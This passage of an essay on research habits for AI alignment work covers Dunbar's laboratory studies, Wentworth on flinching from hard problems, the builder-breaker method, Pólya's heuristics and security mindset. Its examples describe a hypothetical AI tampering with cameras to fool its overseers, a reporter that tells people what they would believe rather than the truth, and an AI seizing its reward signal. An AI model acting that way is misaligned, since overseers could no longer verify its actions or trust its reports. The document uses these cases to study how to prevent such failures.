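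Carlsmith also slows down in conversation. When a concept begins to feel empty, he looks for an example he believes in. After winning an argument, he asks whether he learned anything about the world from it, and he notices that his standards rise when he asks this.

He bases all this on introspection and claims no mastery. Thinking can feel real and still be mistaken, and a vivid scene can seem more probable than it is. He also accepts that real thinking takes more effort and is not always worth it. Habit is enough for deciding whether to take a jacket, for example. He thinks the value of the extra effort grows roughly with the stakes and difficulty of the topic, so it makes sense for a researcher choosing what to work on for the next year.

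### What scientists do with unexpected results

Psychologists have recorded working scientists as they dealt with surprises. Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He relied on recordings of the labs' weekly meetings because the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed.

*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed twelve meetings from three laboratories. More than half of the results (223 of 417) contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed 196 of these on a problem with the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for only 27.

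It was reasonable for the scientists to suspect the method first, even if it looks like explaining away, because they knew from experience that experiments often go wrong. They followed up 154 of the surprises, and 84 recurred. For those 84 they now proposed 51 theoretical explanations and only 33 methodological ones. If they had revised their theories after every surprise, they would often have been responding to an error. However, they didn't follow up the other 69, so nobody knows what they missed.

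Fugelsang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with 32 participants. Participants learned how a red pill might or might not affect mood, then saw 40 patients' cases one at a time. When the pill had no plausible way of working, participants at first gave too little weight to strong evidence that it made people happy. This bias had mostly disappeared by the fortieth case.

*How scientists think* looks more closely at how one laboratory responded to surprises. Over four meetings, its members discussed 22 expected results, 18 unexpected ones, and 30 from exploratory experiments for which nobody had made a prediction. Dunbar counted 23 exchanges about the expected results and 176 about the unexpected ones. Ten of the surprises contradicted the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of those led to new hypotheses. Dunbar saw little attempt to explain the surprises away, which is hard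 to reconcile with the later count of 196 out of 223. The later count covers far more results, so it is probably the better guide to how scientists first react.

The group matters because a researcher who has an explanation still has to convince her colleagues. In one talk about HIV, a researcher drew eleven conclusions from his data, and other members of the laboratory narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. An independent alignment researcher has no group like this to question her conclusions unless she arranges one, and doing so might help her more than training herself to notice things alone.

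Dunbar chose laboratories that were already famous, and he had no mediocre ones for comparison. His recordings therefore show that successful scientists pay attention to surprises, but not that this made them successful. Dunbar also gave students a simulated genetics laboratory in which their first hypothesis would fail. According to the website Global Cognition, some students kept looking for support for that hypothesis, and none of them found the actual mechanism. Others made explaining the odd results their new goal, and they tended to find the mechanism. This is better evidence on whether pursuing surprises helps, but the students chose their own approach, so the abler ones may have been more likely to change course.

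In 1993 Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven ways in which people respond to data that contradict a theory. They can ignore the data, reject them, declare them outside the theory's scope, set them aside for later, reinterpret them to fit, change a minor part of the theory, or change the theory itself. Any of these can be correct. Yudkowsky, for example, should have rejected the data. A researcher can use the list to ask which of the seven she has just done, and whether she did it deliberately.

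In 2014, Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and colleagues studied whether confusion helps people learn. Students discussed research methods with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, who sometimes contradicted each other. Students who were confused by the contradictions did substantially better on later tests, including tests on new problems, while the contradictions made no difference to the other students. However, the experimenters could not assign people to be confused, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they were listening.

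Students' reports of confusion barely changed when the characters disagreed, so the researchers had to infer it from the answers students gave immediately afterwards. If people can be confused without being able to report it, training may help them recognize it. D'Mello and Graesser also found that confusion helps only if the learner can work through it, and otherwise tends to turn into frustration and then boredom. The students were learning a subject with known answers, but an alignment researcher may stay confused for months, and noticing her confusion will not by itself keep her interested.

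### Which oddities deserve the time?

One objection is that a researcher who stops at every oddity will never finish anything. For *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed two astronomers studying images of a galaxy and a physicist studying a simulation of a laser hitting a pellet. The astronomers noticed something anomalous about every six minutes and the physicist about every four. At those rates, a researcher would notice 80 or more anomalies in a full working day.

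Trickett and colleagues saw no sign that scientists could tell which anomalies would be quick to resolve. When the physicist failed to find a peak that he expected, he suspected that the scale of the image was too small to show it, and quickly checked by changing the scale. The astronomers spent much longer on a patch of gas where stars should have been forming but were not. They discussed it, agreed to "gloss over it", and went on to other parts of the galaxy. But over roughly the next twenty minutes they kept returning to it, proposed four more explanations, and considered whether collecting more data would be worthwhile.

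The astronomers could notice so much because they did not investigate everything at once. Noticing takes seconds, and so does writing a line about what does not fit. The objection applies to pursuing oddities, which a researcher has to do selectively. Dunbar found that the biologists tended to ignore a surprise if it came early in a project and concerned only an auxiliary assumption, one they had made to get the experiment to work. They paid attention if it threatened a central assumption of the field or came late in the project.

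The best rule is for the researcher to write down every oddity and check the measurement at once if that takes only minutes. She should stop the main work only if the oddity would overturn the main conclusion if real, or if it comes back after the check. She rereads the rest of the list before building further on the result. The high first-layer score in the lie-detection example would justify stopping immediately, because it threatened the claim that the probe detects lying. A strangely worded answer in three transcripts out of two thousand would stay on the list.

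Quick checks are easy to justify. If a check takes ten minutes and has a 5% chance of saving a month of work, about 160 hours, it saves eight hours on average. A check that takes a week needs a much better reason. No one has tested the whole rule, and it will miss some anomalies that only look minor. Rereading the list reduces this risk, since several small oddities may have one cause.

The rule is harder to apply to conceptual research, because there is no experiment to repeat. The nearest equivalent is to build a second example that differs on the surface and see whether the same difficulty appears. Suppose a researcher feels that something is wrong with a proposal for keeping a powerful AI aimed at making diamonds, but can't say what. She can try the same proposal on a system that is only supposed to sort parcels. If the same step bothers her, the problem is probably in the proposal, not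 in the choice of example.

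## What can a researcher do when there is no clear next step?

A researcher who has worked out exactly what confuses her may still not know how to start on it. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that many newcomers to alignment go wrong at this point. His fictional example, Carol, is studying eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows. She realises that a capable system could tamper with the cameras and other sensors that people use to check on it. People would then be unable to see that anything was wrong or tell whether a remedy had worked. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors at all. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has reached the core of the problem. But she sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds she returns to something easier.

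This is flinching, which means turning by reflex from a hard problem to an easier one because you can't see how to approach the hard one. The justification comes afterwards. Carol may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption. Participants in Raymond Arnold's workshops with the puzzle game Baba Is You apparently reacted this way very reliably. She may also say that partial progress is still useful, or that her work will help align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks she most often gives no reason, because the people around her treat the work as useful and that is enough encouragement. He expects people who are argued out of one justification to find another, so he thinks the field has to deal with the flinch itself.

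Wentworth admits that he is speculating about what goes on in other people's heads, and apologises to them for it. He also assumes that most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

### Why easy problems attract more people

Wentworth's other explanation is a selection effect, which can occur even if nobody flinches from the hard problems. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress and stays. Funders can see Bob's results but can hardly measure whether they make a catastrophe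 less likely, so they keep paying him.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people enter the field, half to work on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, 80% of those on easy problems stay in the field, but only 40% of those on hard ones do. After two years, 32 people are working on easy problems and 8 on hard ones. Four-fifths of the remaining researchers are on easy problems, even though nobody changed topic out of fear.

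Wentworth applies the same reasoning to AI companies. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first will find it convenient to adopt the views of whichever safety thinker seems most compatible with racing. tsvibt likewise warns that the most important problems are hard to explain to outsiders, so people who work on them get less money, mentoring and collaboration. He would rather a researcher openly decide that these drawbacks are too great than take a job on a related problem and persuade herself that it addresses the hard parts.

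Wentworth concedes that under this model the easy problems might still be the right ones, but selection would fill the field with them whether or not they were. So the number of people working on a problem is little evidence of its importance, and Bob's success in getting funded is not evidence against his work.

### When an easier problem is the right place to start

Terence Tao describes how mathematicians typically solve a major problem, often over years and with several people involved. They pick out a simple case, solve it, and try the same method on the full problem, where it fails. They stretch the method to cover a few more cases and realise that it depends on some property those cases share. Then they look for cases without the property and make the simplest of them their next target. They use what went wrong on the hard problem to choose the next easy one.

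A problem can also be too hard to be worth taking on. One commenter on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* imagines the mathematician Richard Hamming advising researchers to find the important problems in their field and then make sure they can solve them. Someone with no method of attack may do better on a smaller problem that she can finish.

Wentworth could accept all this and still say that Carol is fooling herself. But a researcher with good reasons for simplifying would say much the same things as one who had flinched. For example, some researchers have seriously argued for using near-term AI systems to solve the harder problems, and their argument isn't wrong just because someone who flinched might borrow it.

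Better evidence would come from checking whether the simplification removes the main difficulty. For most of their work on eliciting latent knowledge, researchers at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumed that the people answering training questions never make mistakes. This makes the problem easier but keeps the main difficulty, since a model could still learn to imitate those people and leave out what they cannot see. But if Carol assumes that nobody can tamper with the sensors, the difficulty that worried her disappears. She can check for this by describing how the original problem could end in failure, then asking whether the same failure could happen in her simplified version.

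Her later behaviour would be evidence too. Before starting, she could write down what she is leaving out and how she would use a result on the full problem. If after six months she has results but has not tried to use them that way, she probably flinched. Another sign would be if a colleague showed that her results could not help with the full problem, and she kept the project and changed only her reason for doing it. Wentworth doesn't offer a count for the field as a whole, but someone could collect projects that promised partial progress and check how many were later used on a harder version of the problem.

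### Building and breaking

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the builder-breaker method, which nearly always gives a researcher something to do next. They use it on a problem much like Carol's.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's devices, and the vault's owners watch through a camera. Part of the system is a predictor, a model that takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they would like best. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

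The predictor must in some sense represent the trick, or it could not predict what the camera will show afterwards. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

In each round, the builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which the training might fail. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. The builder can then argue that the situation is impossible or that training would not produce the bad reporter. If this argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another situation; otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal. One person can play both parts.

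The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does and supply the correct answers. The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things people cannot follow.

The breaker supposes that the predictor and the people represent the world differently. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A good reporter would find where the predictor places the diamond and translate that into human terms. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. The bad reporter is the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

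People are always right on the easy questions, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. The data therefore doesn't ensure that training will produce the translator. If people had made a few mistakes, training would even favour the simulator, because it would copy those mistakes. When the strong AI then swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is there.

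For the second round, the builder needs training questions on which the two reporters disagree. A trusted operator runs the vault by hand, tries to fool an observer, and supplies the answers to the questions. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the same wrong answer and loses points, while the translator answers correctly.

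The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator. It still reasons only with human concepts, but it checks for all 100 weaknesses and finds number 9. In training it gives a wrong answer only when the predictor itself misses the trick, and then the translator does too, so their scores are equal again. Later the AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The thorough simulator has no concept for this, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

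This second failure is more informative than the first because it rules out every scheme that relies only on people thinking up better tricks, so the training data has to go beyond what people understand. In the next round, the builder lets AI assistants do science and explain the results to people. The breaker answers that training a predictor might be a much more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process people could follow. After several rounds, the researchers narrowed the problem to what they call ontology identification, which means matching the concepts inside a model to human concepts when the two may not correspond.

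Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem that had not been solved. The proposal was to penalise any reporter that would work with many different predictors. A human simulator would, because it needs only the predicted video. The counterexample is a reporter that escapes the penalty by first testing whether the predictor is working as expected.

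### What to do in each position

Christiano's *My research methodology* lists what he does depending on how the game stands.

| Position | Next step |
|---|---|
| He knows no way for a family of methods to fail | Look for a failure that defeats the whole family |
| He still cannot find one | Specify the method in more detail, so that failures are easier to find |
| The method is precise and he still cannot find one | Build it and see how it works in practice |
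| Every method fails | Design a new one around the known failures |
| Every method fails and he has no new idea | Describe the failures in more detail and check whether they are really possible |
| He has many failures and no new method | Look for a common reason, which might show that alignment is impossible |

The fifth row is the most useful to someone who is stuck, because it gives them something to do without a new idea. Christiano once supposed that a model might make all its predictions by simulating the world in terms of atoms, and that one promising method would then fail. When he worked through the details, he saw that such a simulation was impossible if the computer running it was part of the world being simulated. He was briefly relieved, but a less detailed simulation caused the same difficulty for the method.

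Christiano rejects a method if he can think of any plausible way for it to fail, however unlikely, because he wants methods that work whatever future AI systems are like. He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method that met this standard on paper. A reader of Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* objected that such rules push researchers into a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose someone rewards a model for approaching diamonds. A breaker will say that the model might learn to pursue the reward signal instead. The reader thought that whether this happens depends on details of training that researchers could investigate now, and that rejecting ordinary training at once might mean rejecting the best option.

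Demski replied that the builder can make this argument. He also allows the builder to claim only that a plan will probably work, but the builder must then state the assumptions that make each failure unlikely. This answers most of the objection, as long as researchers remember that a counterexample shows only that a plan could fail. For example, the breaker claims only that rewarding AI systems doesn't guarantee that they won't seize control of their own reward signal, though Demski can see why someone who reads a lot of alignment research might conclude that they are sure to do so.

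The breaker can also waste time by objecting to details. Demski wants each counterexample to rule out as many similar proposals as possible. tsvibt goes further and tells researchers to draw a sweeping conclusion from a failure, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute it. He thinks beginners should play the game five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, mainly on complete proposals for a safe and useful AI. Someone who studies only one component can unknowingly move the difficulty into another that she never examines.

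### Pólya's questions

Builder-breaker needs a first proposal. *How to Solve It* (1945), by the mathematician George Pólya, is a book of questions that can help people who are stuck on a problem find one.

One of his questions is whether the solver knows a related problem. Someone who wants the length of a box's diagonal may already know how to find the diagonal of a rectangle. The diagonal of the floor, the height of the box and the diagonal she wants form a right-angled triangle, so she can use the same method twice, first to find the floor's diagonal and then the box's.

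She can also ask whether dropping a condition would let her solve part of the problem. Pólya's example is to draw a square inside a given triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides. If this is too hard, she can ignore the right-hand side and draw a few of the many squares that have two corners on the base and a third on the left-hand side. She then notices that their fourth corners all lie on a straight line through the triangle's bottom left corner. The point where that line meets the right-hand side is the fourth corner of the square she wanted. The relaxed problem helped because she studied how its solutions varied and then, unlike Carol, restored the condition.

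Pólya also recommends working backwards. Suppose someone has a four-litre and a nine-litre container and wants exactly six litres of water. She begins by imagining six litres in the large container. She could get there by pouring three litres out of the full container, which would work if the small one already held one litre and had room for only three more. She can get that one litre by filling the large container and using the small one to remove four litres twice, so she starts there.

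A researcher can treat the vault in the same way. She wants its owners to reject any plan that tampers with the camera. They could do this if the reporter's answers were truthful, which they would be if training favoured the direct translator over the human simulator. So she needs a question that the two would answer differently, or some other reason for training to favour the translator. She can start looking for such a question today, and that search led to the second round above.

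A researcher can reason backwards only if she can describe the end state well enough to ask what would come before it. Mark Xu also recommends working with a clear purpose. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, he tells researchers to ask what they hope to learn before they start a calculation. One reader replied that this advice would have kept Charles Darwin off the *Beagle*, since he did not join the voyage to find a theory of evolution. Michael Faraday also did many of his experiments on electricity because they seemed interesting. When a researcher cannot say what a solution would look like, some aimless exploration may be better.

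Pólya starts with simpler questions, about what is unknown, what is given and what conditions a solution must meet. Later he asks whether the solver has used everything she was given. To answer, she has to write out everything she knows. Xu shows how much this can reveal with a tiny version of the vault. Let *d* mean that the diamond is there and *h* that someone has hacked the cameras. Each of two cameras shows a diamond if either is true:

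camera 1 = *d* or *h*

camera 2 = *d* or *h*

Swapping *d* and *h* leaves both lines unchanged. So no method that uses only these two lines can tell a real diamond from a hack, and adding a third camera of the same kind would not help. Xu then asks what the simple model has left out. A researcher might answer that a hack requires someone to tamper with the cameras, while the diamond only has to stay where it is. She can add that difference to the model and try again.

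A researcher can do this too early. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth describes people who never make their abstract ideas concrete, and others who settle too soon on arbitrary definitions. Xu suggests building two different simple models of the same situation, which would help the second group. If the researcher's intuition gives a different answer in each, at least one model has left out something important.

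### Finding where an idea fails

The breaker's skill resembles what computer security experts call security mindset. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier gives the example of a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. His friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card. He thinks engineers usually ask how to make a thing work, while security professionals ask how to make it fail.

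Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks two skills are involved, which he explains in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017). The easier skill, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer who fears that someone will steal a file of passwords might hide the file, then encrypt it, then hide the key somewhere else. But an attacker who can read the hidden file can probably read the hidden key too, and five more keys would add little protection.

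The harder skill is to find the assumption the whole defence depends on and remove it if possible. Here the assumption is that nobody can read the file. A programmer with security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password, made by a process that is easy to run but extremely hard to reverse, so an attacker who reads the file still does not have the passwords. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what she typed and compares the result with the stored version.

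Yudkowsky also explains why testing cannot replace this skill. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of causing trouble, so random tests would never find the fault. An attacker who understands the program might find it in an afternoon. The danger comes from a search for the rare case, and the searcher need not be a person. The AI in the vault may tamper with the camera simply because it searches for actions that produce the best-looking video.

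In one of Yudkowsky's AI examples, a system improves itself overnight while nobody is watching. When someone told him that it was unlikely to improve dangerously fast, he answered that nobody should have to guess, because the designers could make it pause after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve more. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he adds that a merely paranoid programmer can often manage on a simple, familiar system by looking up the standard protections. People trying to align AI more capable than themselves are working on a very new kind of system, which has no standard protections to look up.

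By this standard, the builder's second proposal in the vault example was ordinary paranoia. It blocked one bad reporter but assumed that the AI would never think of a trick beyond human understanding. Demski thinks builder-breaker is a good way to understand security mindset, because the builder tries to base the case for safety on as few assumptions as possible and to make each one plausible.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can teach the harder skill by explaining it. If a few maxims were enough, he writes, the internet would look very different. The internet's poor security is weak evidence for this, because companies also ship insecure software to save money or meet a deadline. His comparison with other professions is a better argument. People can listen to a mathematician explain why one line of proof looks promising, agree with every word, and still be unable to judge the next one. He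 does expect even people with a gift for the skill to improve greatly with practice, and he does not say that it is purely innate.

Schneier also thought a security mindset was far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, which made him curious about a course at the University of Washington. Its teacher, Tadayoshi Kohno, had students write security reviews of everyday things for a blog, including traffic lights, smart pill boxes and their own dormitories. One student had collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name. She saw that a thief could do the same, and considered whether the dealership should be stricter. In the University of Washington's *How to think like a security professional*, the instructor said that some of the technical material would be out of date in ten years, but that students could apply the mindset to new technology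 for the rest of their lives.

The reviews show that students could find weaknesses when a teacher asked them to. Neither Schneier nor the course blog compares the reviews with what the same students could do beforehand, or with what other computer science students could do. People who choose a security course may already enjoy looking for loopholes. Even a clear success would not answer Yudkowsky's doubt, because the exercise mainly trains students to imagine attackers, which is the part he considers easier to teach. Answering it would require students to redesign an unfamiliar system and judges to count the risky assumptions the students removed.

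In a comment on Schneier's essay, Emmett Shear, a programmer who had founded a company and was in charge of its security, wrote that he could not build things and look for ways to exploit them on the same day, and that trying to do both gave him a headache. A researcher working alone could likewise spend one day developing a proposal as well as she can, then wait until the next day to look for flaws in it.

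## When should a researcher keep going on a problem that stays unclear?

A researcher can spend a year making proposals and finding flaws in them, and end up with only a list of failed ones. She may be close to an answer, or the problem may be beyond her, and she often cannot tell which.

The case for carrying on is that some questions take years to answer, with little visible progress on the way. Charles Darwin knew that breeders change animals by choosing which ones to mate, but he took more than a year to see that nature could do the choosing. Hendrik Lorentz worked out the central equations of special relativity between 1892 and 1904, but the theory itself came from Einstein in 1905. If everyone stops early, nobody answers questions like these. Suppose a problem needs three years of one person's work, most of it spent building an understanding that she can't yet write down. If ten people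 in turn each give up after a year, they will have worked on it for ten years without solving it.

But a researcher who stays with one problem is not working on another, and that problem may be a dead end.

### Wicked problems

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Holden Karnofsky calls a problem wicked when it is vaguely defined and he can't say exactly what he is trying to do or how he will know he has done it. His example comes from 2007, when he and Elie Hassenfeld had just founded GiveWell, which recommends charities. They had chosen their top charity, and he sat down to write a page explaining what the choice meant.

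Karnofsky first wrote that GiveWell had found the charity that saves the most lives per dollar. This was too strong, because he had no idea how to compare it with cancer research, and most of the evidence for it came from the charity itself. In a second, scrupulously honest version, he wrote that GiveWell had emailed 107 organisations, 59 had replied, and he and Hassenfeld had chosen largely arbitrarily among 12 finalists. This was so weak that he couldn't see why anyone would read it.

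After a break he thought of an intermediate claim: the top charities were the ones with "verifiable, demonstrated" impact. To defend it, he decided to check the websites of 48 charities that had not taken part. He got through six in the first hour and expected to finish in a day. Then he reached a charity that builds wells and started reading studies about wells. Two weeks later he had covered only ten more charities. He tried to finish in a one-week sprint and got 60% of the way through. He eventually found that he could have avoided all this work by wording his claim differently.

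Karnofsky reconstructed this from memory and warns that it is probably not literally accurate. One commenter on *The Wicked Problem Experience* suggested, without quite endorsing the idea, that the problem wasn't wicked, because others had reached similar recommendations much faster with simple rules of thumb. If so, his misery came partly from his own approach, which is also the subject of his advice.

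The sequel, *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, recommends four habits that conscientious people tend to see as faults. Laziness means changing the claim when a question is too hard to settle, or writing down a best guess and listing the question for later. Impatience means interrupting oneself often to ask why the current task matters. The sequel also advises against the absorbed state that many people hope for at work, because someone absorbed in a plan won't notice when it stops making sense. Hubris means trusting that one has something useful to say even after losing track of what it is. Self-preservation means backing away from an impossible task instead of making a heroic effort.

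So Karnofsky persists with a broad question and gives up particular plans quickly. This works well for a report on charities, where a more modest claim can still help donors. It is riskier in alignment. A researcher who can't show that a powerful AI system would be safe can switch to a claim she can defend, but this won't make the system any safer, and she may only be avoiding the harder problem.

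### A year at MIRI

Thomas Kwa worked on a problem of this kind at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, full time until March and quarter time after that. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a discussion of how it went, with replies from several of his teammates. He started with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three others joined later. Nate Soares advised them for about four hours a day, one week in every six.

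The team set out to describe Soares's "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities outrun its alignment. The work gradually became an attempt to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. For most of the year, the team would examine an angle, realise that it was intractable or wasn't what they wanted, and drop it after a few days to a few months. Kwa thinks this kind of research is unforgiving because work on an angle is useless unless the angle is both tractable and relevant. He felt the team learned very little from the angles they dropped.

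Soares was trying to teach the team a method of deconfusion. The researcher finds two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. The team practised on free will. In their example, Asher drives past a cliff without swerving and feels "I could have swerved", but in a deterministic universe swerving was impossible. Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could". He later explained that settling on a definition at this point removes the conflict before the researcher can learn anything more from it. He became much better at analysing a pair of intuitions but never learned to come up with a promising pair himself.

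A group at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had used something similar when studying how to infer what people want from what they do. Theorems showed that this was impossible in general, but people do it all the time. The group moved on to ordinary theory and experiments fairly quickly, but Kwa's team never did. Kwa guessed that the Berkeley problem was simpler.

Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with the team's output. He blamed the team's limited research experience in the field, Soares's unusual methods, and difficulty communicating with Soares. Soares withheld most of his own detailed ideas because he thought they might help people build more capable AI, and the rules on sharing his ideas discouraged the team from showing its work to outsiders. When the team eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have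 left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

Kwa also spent a few months on two side projects, including one on how neural networks transfer style, before learning that Soares had never been excited about either. Soares remembered this differently. He had seen no way for the projects to help, but told Kwa to go ahead if he thought he could learn something, because he wanted to teach people to follow their own curiosity. He also said that he had been reluctant to mentor anyone and had agreed to give only occasional attention.

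### How the others saw it

Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, agreed that the project failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment, but he had learned more in those months than in any other part of his life. He found Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems odd, because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was a large part of the skill they were trying to learn.

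Gillen gave the example of trying to build a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with an agent that pictured the world as a network of linked variables. It could replace one part of the network with a more detailed version and leave the goal alone. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. They worked through small cases and patched the model, but this created the new difficulty that the agent had to predict its own future planning. Gillen had arrived at the reason for some of MIRI's earlier theoretical work without intending to. He discovered nothing new to the field, but he could say exactly why each version had failed.

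Hebbar was still pursuing a direction he had started in June, which he found concrete enough to work on. Barnett was disappointed with the results but thought he had become much better at seeing where a proposal would fail. He also said that the team often lost months on work that Soares considered unpromising, and that they understood what Soares wanted only around June, when it was too late. So some of the time was lost to poor communication more than to the difficulty of deconfusion.

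A year without success is also weaker evidence that a problem is hopeless than it feels. Suppose a competent team spends two months on each angle, and each has a 10% chance of success. The team can try six angles in a year, and the chance that all six fail is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If the team initially thought the problem was equally likely to be this hard or hopeless, a year without success should raise its estimate that the problem is hopeless from 50% to only about 65%.

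Kwa also wanted to move on because better data might achieve more than harder thinking. In the 1940s John von Neumann reasoned that living things must store hereditary information digitally, but he got no further. Biologists found the structure of DNA with the help of X-ray images. If AI is similar, a theorist should stop now and come back when experiments have produced more to work with. One reader trained in neuroscience objected that the search for DNA had been guided by Erwin Schrödinger's 1944 prediction that the hereditary molecule would be a crystal without a repeating pattern. She thought neuroscience showed the problem with collecting data for a century without a theory of which facts matter. Kwa partly agreed, but still planned to look for projects with better feedback, while Gillen wanted to stay with the confusing problems because so few others were working on them.

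### Trying the riskiest step first

When a project has identifiable steps, a researcher can at least find out sooner if it will fail. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with the step that has the highest chance of failure per unit of time. He used to start with the easy parts, as is natural, then reach the hard part and find an obstacle that made the earlier work useless.

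Suppose a project needs two steps. Step A takes two weeks and succeeds 90% of the time, and step B takes one week and succeeds 40% of the time. If the first step fails, the researcher doesn't have to do the second, so the average costs are:

A first: 2 + (0.9 × 1) = 2.9 weeks

B first: 1 + (0.4 × 2) = 1.8 weeks

The project has the same 36% chance of success either way, but starting with B saves more than a week on average.

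With many steps there are too many possible orders to compare, so Steinhardt calculates a failure rate for each step and starts with the highest. The rate is ln(1/*p*) divided by the time the step takes, where *p* is its chance of success. Here A has a rate of about 0.05 per week and B about 0.92, so B goes first. This method assumes that a failure can appear at any moment during a step. If failures appear only at the end, the best order may change. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The easy task should go first if failures appear only at the end, but starting with the hard one is slightly better if they can appear earlier.

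He goes further and advises running a small test of every step before completing any of them. Someone who plans to train a model on a huge dataset can first download a few thousand examples and read some of them. He made little progress for over a year before he worked this way, and afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes contributed too.

Steinhardt admits that his numbers are made up and that people can't estimate such odds well. A bad estimate often matters little for choosing the order. In the example above, B should go first unless its chance of success is above 95%. But a bad estimate matters a great deal for deciding whether to do the project at all. If B succeeds 40% of the time, someone who tried many similar projects would spend an average of five weeks per success. If B succeeds only 4% of the time, the average would be 30 weeks.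 A researcher facing a new kind of problem may have no way to tell these cases apart.

Some laboratories can estimate the chance that another trial will succeed. In *Exploit or Explore?*, Zhuo (2022) studied a group of laboratories that worked out the shapes of proteins in a $1.3 billion US government programme. About 98% of their experimental trials failed, but they could base their estimates on records of nearly a million trials. They tried 71% of the proteins only once and fewer than 4% more than ten times. In Zhuo's simulations, they would have produced 51% fewer results if they had never tried uncertain projects in order to learn from them. This supports trying many things briefly when projects are plentiful and similar and failure is obvious. An alignment theorist has only a few dissimilar approaches to try and no comparable record of past trials.

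The rule has a worse problem with deconfusion, because it assumes that the researcher knows when a step has failed. If the riskiest step is to state the question clearly, and she hasn't managed it after a week, she can't tell whether the step has failed or needs another week.

### Determination and taking breaks

Determination alone probably doesn't explain who succeeds at such problems. Psychologists have studied it under the name of grit, which combines perseverance with passion for long-term goals. Credé, Tynan and Harms (2016), in *Much Ado About Grit*, combined results from 88 samples with 66,807 people and found only a moderate correlation between grit and performance. For academic performance, the correlation was 0.18, according to *Does grit protect against the adverse effects of depression on academic achievement?*, so differences in grit are associated with about 3% of the variation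 in academic performance.

The two parts of grit also differ in how well they predict grades. *Measuring Perseverance and Passion in Distance Education Students* cites a meta-analysis in which grades had a correlation of 0.20 with perseverance but only 0.08 with keeping the same interests over time. A researcher can work hard for years and change topics several times, and these figures give little reason to think that changing topics does harm. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* mentions some later, more favorable research in Finland and China, in which grit, and especially perseverance, predicted pupils' achievement even after allowing for their earlier results. But students work on problems that other people have already solved, so we can't learn much from these studies about a researcher who doesn't know whether her problem has a solution.

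The evidence is better for putting a problem aside and returning to it later, which psychologists call incubation. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 52 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations on creative tasks. At that size, a typical person who took a break would do better than about 65% of those who did not.

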